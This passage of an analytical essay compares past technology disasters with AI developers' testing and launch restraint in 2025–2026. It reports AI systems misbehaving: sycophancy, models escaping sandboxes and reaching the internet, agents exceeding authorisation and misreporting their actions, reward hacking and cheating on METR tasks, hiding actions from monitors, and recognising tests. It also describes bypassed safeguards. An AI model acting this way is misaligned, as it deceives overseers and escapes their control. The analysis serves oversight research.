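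If this explanation is right, carelessness is hard to recognise from inside an organisation, because each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before. But the culture should not excuse too much, because several engineers saw the danger that evening and argued against the launch.

A run of successes had also encouraged false confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Shuttles had launched 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 70%, so those flights were very weak evidence of who was right. The managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss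 to support their figure with 95% confidence.

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. In 2003 it lost Columbia and its crew of seven after insulating foam damaged the wing. Investigators found that managers had again grown used to a kind of damage that the original design did not allow.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test meant to improve safety. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. A delay left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators ran the reactor at very low power, withdrew too many control rods and disabled several protections.

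Soviet officials blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and at first international experts largely agreed. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised that judgement in a report, *INSAG-7*, which put much more weight on the reactor's design. At low power, with most of the control rods withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reaction in part of the core. Engineers had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers knew about it, but nobody fixed it in time or made the danger clear to reactor operators.

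According to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, two workers died at the Chernobyl plant and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. More than 300,000 people eventually had to leave their homes. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the affected governments, projected that the radiation might kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Belarus estimated its economic losses over 30 years at $235 billion.

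Buhl and colleagues would count hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe, so Chernobyl probably qualifies on damage, even though its death toll is far below their threshold. It was still a regional disaster. Governments agreed on new treaties about reporting nuclear accidents within months, and engineers modified the other reactors of the same type.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a small programming error, in which the update made the software try to read a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20. An automated checker should have caught the mistake but was itself faulty. Earlier updates of the same kind had worked because none used the 21st item, and their success added to the company's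 confidence.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program gradually, and customers could choose to install them later. But it sent updates that helped the program recognise new threats to everyone at once. When one of these updates was faulty, CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these updates in stages and lets customers control when they receive them.

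The accident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a company can be careful with launches it considers important and still neglect those it considers routine. AI developers also make small changes after a model's launch, such as new instructions or wider permissions. A company that tests only new models could miss a later change that matters more than the launch did.

### What airlines did differently

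Commercial aviation shows that people can make a dangerous technology very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that a passenger boarding a flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack, and that by 2018–2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights.

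Flying became safer through outside oversight as well as the good intentions of aircraft makers. Authorities have to approve a design before it carries passengers. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American crews have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator that might punish them. Aircraft also fly so often that faults tend to recur, which helps investigators find them.

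Aviation's safety system can still fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator calculated that the model might have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second one crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. A congressional committee made the calculation public that December.

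Aviation also learned slowly, from accidents that killed many thousands of people over several decades. Its record supports deploying AI gradually if failures will be frequent and limited before any are disastrous. If an early failure could be enormous, learning mainly from accidents, as airlines did, would do far too much harm.

### How much these cases can prove

Somebody with relevant expertise had noticed the danger, or at least a sign of it, before each of Bravo, the Cutter accident, Challenger and Chernobyl. The organisations involved were mostly competent, and two of them employed some of the best scientists in the world. This is good evidence for one step towards catastrophe, in which testers miss a danger or managers overrule them. NASA launched Challenger despite a warning, so people who think serious companies would never do this need a reason to expect AI companies to behave better.

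But these cases became famous because they went wrong. Managers also overrule many warnings that turn out to be false alarms, and few people write about those. When managers heed a correct warning, there is usually no accident. To estimate how often organisations fail, we therefore have to count the successes too. The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands area, and Kunkle and Ristvet say that Bravo was the only American test that caused prompt harm to civilians. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Both rates are about 1.5%, which is partly a coincidence, and neither would be reassuring for a technology whose failure could kill millions.

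None of the accidents became a global catastrophe. That gives some reassurance about large disasters that people could survive and record, but none about extinction, because no one would be left to record it. The harm also stayed limited partly for physical reasons that had little to do with how careful people were, such as the limited fuel in a reactor and the small number of people aboard a shuttle.

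Reform usually followed these accidents, which supports the optimists, but it always came after the harm. It worked best where the victims were easy to identify and investigators could trace the cause, as with the Cutter vaccine. The islanders of Rongelap waited much longer, and NASA repeated its mistake after 17 years.

### Where AI differs

Physicists could rule out an atomic bomb setting the atmosphere on fire because they understood what would keep such a fire burning. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark is among those who want similar calculations before companies release very advanced AI. Nobody yet has a theory of AI systems that would allow a comparable proof, so any probability developers calculated would depend heavily on judgement. Careless launches are more worrying as a result, since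 developers can't calculate a safe limit and stay well below it. Confident predictions of disaster are also less convincing, because they need a good theory too.

Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, whereas a bad batch of vaccine reaches only the people who receive it and those they infect. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that a company can put a fault on millions of machines within hours. A company can also send out a correction just as quickly, which NASA could not do for a shuttle in flight. An AI developer loses that advantage if it has published the model's weights or if the harm is already permanent.

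Vaccines and booster rockets each have one main job, so engineers know roughly what to test. People use a general AI model for work its developer never considered, and Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise. This variety of uses mostly increases the danger, but it also makes a single flaw less likely to hurt all users at once, and some users, such as hospitals, have their own checks.

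A rocket joint also behaves the same way whether or not engineers are watching it, but an AI model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström argues that this makes testing circular, because developers can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. None of the older technologies had this problem, and it clearly strengthens the case for worry. However, AI developers can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, and change the test if they suspect that the model has recognised it, whereas NASA could launch Challenger on that cold morning only once.

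Finally, all the historical cases here are accidents. Nobody at Cutter was trying to spread polio, and nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail. Many people will look for weaknesses to exploit in a public AI system, so even a perfect record of preventing accidents would not show that its developer could prevent misuse.

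## Whether developers test enough and hold back when they should

Engineers warned NASA about the O-rings the evening before Challenger flew, and managers launched anyway. AI developers can also ignore a warning, or release a system before anyone has had time to find the problem.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its next reasoning model, o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4. One tester called the new schedule "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved. Some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and that it relied on automated tools and tests of near-final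 versions.

OpenAI has a point about automation, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. As an invented example, suppose testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw each day. They would have an 11% chance of finding it in six days and a 97% chance in 180 days. If automation made each day ten times as productive, six days would give them a 70% chance. But some tests are hard to speed up. An uplift study needs people to do the task, and a red team needs time to think of attacks. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Testing a near-final version also misses any risks introduced by later changes.

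By July 2026 testers were complaining about more than one company. Some told Axios that they now got days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and the developer limited how many requests they could send, so they couldn't fully use even that time. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, blamed the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side."

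Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder test of hacking ability, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, saying its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would presumably have meant testing the model on other people's software.

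Outside testers' complaints suggest that launch dates often determine how much testing happens. The complaints don't prove that testing was inadequate, because outside testers see only part of a developer's work and benefit from longer contracts.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

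OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

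Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with other people's. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users liked the new version. Some staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Colleagues had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions than to the staff's concerns, and launched the new version.

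The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

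OpenAI had in effect deployed the update gradually, by trying it on a small group of users first, but the results were misleading. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on what people liked. A bigger trial of the same kind would probably have been just as misleading. OpenAI did recover quickly, restoring the old version within about five days of starting the rollout, because it ran the model on its own computers and the flaw showed up in ordinary conversations.

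This was fairly mild carelessness. OpenAI did a lot of testing, but when the data looked good, it put the burden of proof on people who had doubts, much as NASA had done with its engineers.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has had several worse failures with its chatbot Grok, which replies to people publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to prevent employees from making such changes without review.

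In July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a change to the code around the model, live for about 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Grok was also under instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts and didn't publish a safety report on it until the following month.

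Around New Year 2026, people on X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or very little clothing. It did the same to some pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying customers, and days later said it had blocked such edits of real people for everyone. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. Musk accused his critics of wanting an excuse for censorship.

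People had been using AI to make fake nude pictures for years, so xAI could easily have foreseen this. The company fixed each problem after a public outcry, but its repairs did little to prevent the next one. None of the failures came close to a catastrophe, but if a company misses an obvious danger in an image tool, there is little reason to expect it to catch a subtle one in a far more capable system.

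### Decisions to hold back in 2026

There are many more examples of restraint in 2026 than in earlier years:

| Month | Decision | Who made it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability |
| June | Suspend Claude Fable 5 after launch | Anthropic, because of a US government order | A report by Amazon researchers |
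| June | Offer GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Checks on the model's abilities |
| August | Pause part of OpenAI's training | OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| September | Restrict GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | OpenAI | The model's hacking ability |
| September | Pause training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet |
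| September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model's behaviour in tests |
| November | Delay training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | A higher safety standard, according to Anthropic |

In April Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to trusted organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A public launch without strong safeguards would have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

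OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra was the first model it classed as "Critical" for cyberattacks under its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. This kind of restraint costs the company relatively little, because it can still sell the model's other abilities.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. The company said it was concerned that the model did not reliably keep to its task and to what the user had authorised, and that it did not always report accurately on what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University explained the first concern by saying that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help. An inaccurate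 report makes such overreach harder to discover. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to judge how likely this model was to do harm.

By 19 November, less than eight weeks after news of the cancellation, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi listed among that week's new models in *AI #195*. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause. To find out whether the cause remained, testers would need to try the new model in situations that OpenAI had not used in training.

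### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so the suspension is not an example of a company choosing to withdraw a dangerous product. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend software. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards yet. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

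Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too. This creates a safety margin, because someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will usually reach only behaviour that was never very dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon found such a gap when they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order, and that Anthropic said at the time that it had not received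 detailed written support for the government's concern.

Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If these results are right, the gap gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

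Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product. It says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On this evidence, Fable 5 was not an especially careless launch. The model's suspension also doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to withdraw a model, since it had no choice.

The government also influenced OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 that summer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited the first preview to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

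### The training pauses

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

People disagree about what caused the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, because news of the pause came hours after OpenAI admitted it was investigating those agents. OpenAI instead pointed to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began around 20 September, several days before the public heard about the government websites. OpenAI may therefore have stopped for its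 own reasons. It said it expected to need more pauses.

During the break, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. According to results quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its services. These flaws and mistakes let the agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

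OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training, so the pause was worthwhile. But some of them were presumably present while it trained its most capable models, and it searched this thoroughly only after an accident.

METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

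Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into three companies. Its later delay is a better test of whether a developer will stop without an accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft of the weights. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had led to the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

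According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

The delay seems real, but outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Anthropic was also selling a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, by then, so waiting probably hurt the company less than withdrawing Fable 5.2 would have.

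### What happened to the promises

Although the companies were pausing more often, their commitments became weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also says it will keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

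The clause makes some sense if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, since withholding it then protects fewer people. However, "more protective" could require very little. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could cut its own to 60% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met, while a competitor was gaining customers.

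In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026, and now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

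This is close to what the race model predicts for a developer without a comfortable lead. The argument is reasonable, but any developer can make it, including one that wrongly believes it is the careful one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that companies were retreating from earlier promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. Several of the same companies have since said they would support a slowdown. But the Institute points out that their proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. The proposals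 don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

Broken or diluted promises are a bad sign, but they were a poor guide to what companies did in the following months. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after giving up its pledge, and OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals. A company can evidently be more careful than its rules require, but the public can't rely on this because the rules wouldn't stop the company from deciding differently next time.

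### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published twice a year, is the most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts, including Russell, graded the companies on evidence the Institute had collected up to 3 June. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and each graded only the categories that fitted their expertise. The Institute averaged their grades within each category, then averaged the categories to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

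| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
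| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The table leaves out information sharing, in which Anthropic got its best grade, and existential safety, which covers the companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

The Institute's criticism of xAI fits the Grok failures. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking bad test results to launch decisions. It also objected that OpenAI's executives can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, it published advice that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, rather than afterwards.

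The grades have serious weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that they depend largely on published policies, research, press reports and what the companies disclose. A secretive company can therefore get a bad grade for good work, and the Institute admits that it can't check what companies say about themselves. Only five of the nine companies completed its survey. Some indicators also reward agreement with the Institute. One, for example, gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which publishes its models for download, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach.

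The differences at the top and bottom of the ranking are too large for openness alone to explain. Without the information-sharing category, the published letter grades still average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 0.3 for xAI. The difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is much less meaningful.

In December 2026 the company Gray Swan published test results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 models did best in another test, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text.

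Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios for the reward-hacking test, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. The gap between 1% and 50% is still large. Google DeepMind's result also shows that a company with a fairly good grade for its policies can sell a model that often cheats.

### How much caution the record shows

The public record does not show dependable caution across the industry. Companies differ a great deal, and customers and governments would be wrong to treat them all alike. But the caution of some companies offers limited reassurance, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

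Even the more careful companies often acted after an embarrassment. Developers made six of the eight decisions in the table without a government order or request, and only the two OpenAI pauses were direct responses to an accident. But only one of the six, the restriction of Mythos Preview, came before the Hugging Face break-in. The other five are weaker evidence of foresight because politicians, journalists and the companies' own employees were watching closely by then. Anthropic has the best claim to have acted early, while OpenAI became more willing to stop after July 2026. Both may return to old habits if a year passes without a serious incident, as NASA did after it redesigned the booster joint.

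This record probably undercounts restraint, because companies rarely announce the launches they stop in private. Suppose a company finds serious problems in ten planned launches. It quietly stops eight and goes ahead with two, and both go wrong. The public sees the two bad launches but not the eight the company stopped. Another company that found the same problems, launched all ten and got lucky with eight would look the same from outside.

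Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, so a company has some reason to publicise that decision and keep quiet about an ordinary failure. To work out how often a developer heeds its warnings, an outsider would need a list of every launch it considered, with what the testers found and what the managers decided. Embedded evaluators might be able to compile one.

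## Whether testing can find the dangerous behaviour

If a developer's tests produce no warning, managers will usually go ahead with the launch, so it matters a lot how much a clean result proves about the system's safety.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model through *n* trials and it never does the harmful thing they are looking for. Let *p* be the unknown chance that it does so in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, testers rule out any value of *p* so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

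(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that test result is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day.

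A million automated trials can bring the limit down to 300 failures a day, which may be low enough for minor faults but is far too high for catastrophes. A developer relying on trials alone would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to meet the one-in-ten-million yearly target in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

### Why tests are a poor sample of real use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, which is its weakest assumption. Suppose that 5% of the jobs done by the agent that maintains power-grid software are long, and that it disables a safety check in one out of 50 long jobs but never in short ones. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%. Testers who try 10,000 short jobs see no failures and calculate an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. Trying a million short jobs would lower their limit to 0.0003%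 and make them more confident, but the true rate would still be 0.1%.

If a system shows no dangerous behaviour in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. But the trials may not be independent. Asking 100 questions 100 times each may reveal little more than asking each of them once, in which case the limit is closer to 3%. Attackers also don't choose their inputs at random, so they may cause failures more often than either limit implies.

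The format of a test can change its result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the difference. The paper warns that tests of a bare model mismeasure the safety of the same model working as an agent.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the new model misbehaves, and the company uses this to forecast its behaviour after launch. The same graders then check the new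 model's real conversations to test the forecast.

Across the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the method was good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the actual rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and on their main measure the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove.

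Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample can miss a rare catastrophic failure, as can a small first stage of deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability, often tiny, of producing a given harmful behaviour. The forecasts rely on their finding that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows.

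That would let 10,000 tests cover 10 million uses, a tenth of a day's use in the example above. The method also works only for behaviour testers have thought to look for.

### Whether testers see everything a model can do

Capability tests avoid part of this problem, because a model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack won't do so even once in a billion sessions. But when a model fails a capability test, the testers may not have got the best out of it. Armadin, a company that uses AI to look for weaknesses in its customers' security, says that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks with additional training and human expertise, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin has a commercial interest in making existing tests look weak, but its result suggests that a skilled team can get much more from a model than a quick test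 does. Testers who have a few days and standard tools may therefore miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, which is what safety depends on.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once every leading model scores near the top of a benchmark, the scores no longer show how far any model's ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure. Models now take only months to master evaluations that were supposed to stay difficult for years, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios. High scores can exaggerate ability too. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network equipment maker Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

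Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks didn't allow, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

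| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Estimates of how much skilled work the model could handle therefore ranged from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. METR's standard method gives the lowest figure, which may be too low because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on the assumption that progress had continued at its usual pace,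 which would have hidden any unusual leap in the model's ability.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Results also depend on which version of a model the testers receive. Testers can learn from a version without safeguards what the model would do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights, and from a version with safeguards how hard they are to bypass. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both kinds of result, and found that most reported only one.

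They illustrated the difference with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they first asked chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
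| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Testing only a model's knowledge, or only how often it refuses, can misjudge how dangerous it is. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only knowledge is measured, though o1 refused far more often. Measured only by refusals, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but someone who stole the models' weights and removed the safeguards would get much more help from o1.

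Practice has since improved in at least some cases. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning.

### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous abilities could go undetected before launch, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure this awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or looking for signs of recognition inside the network.

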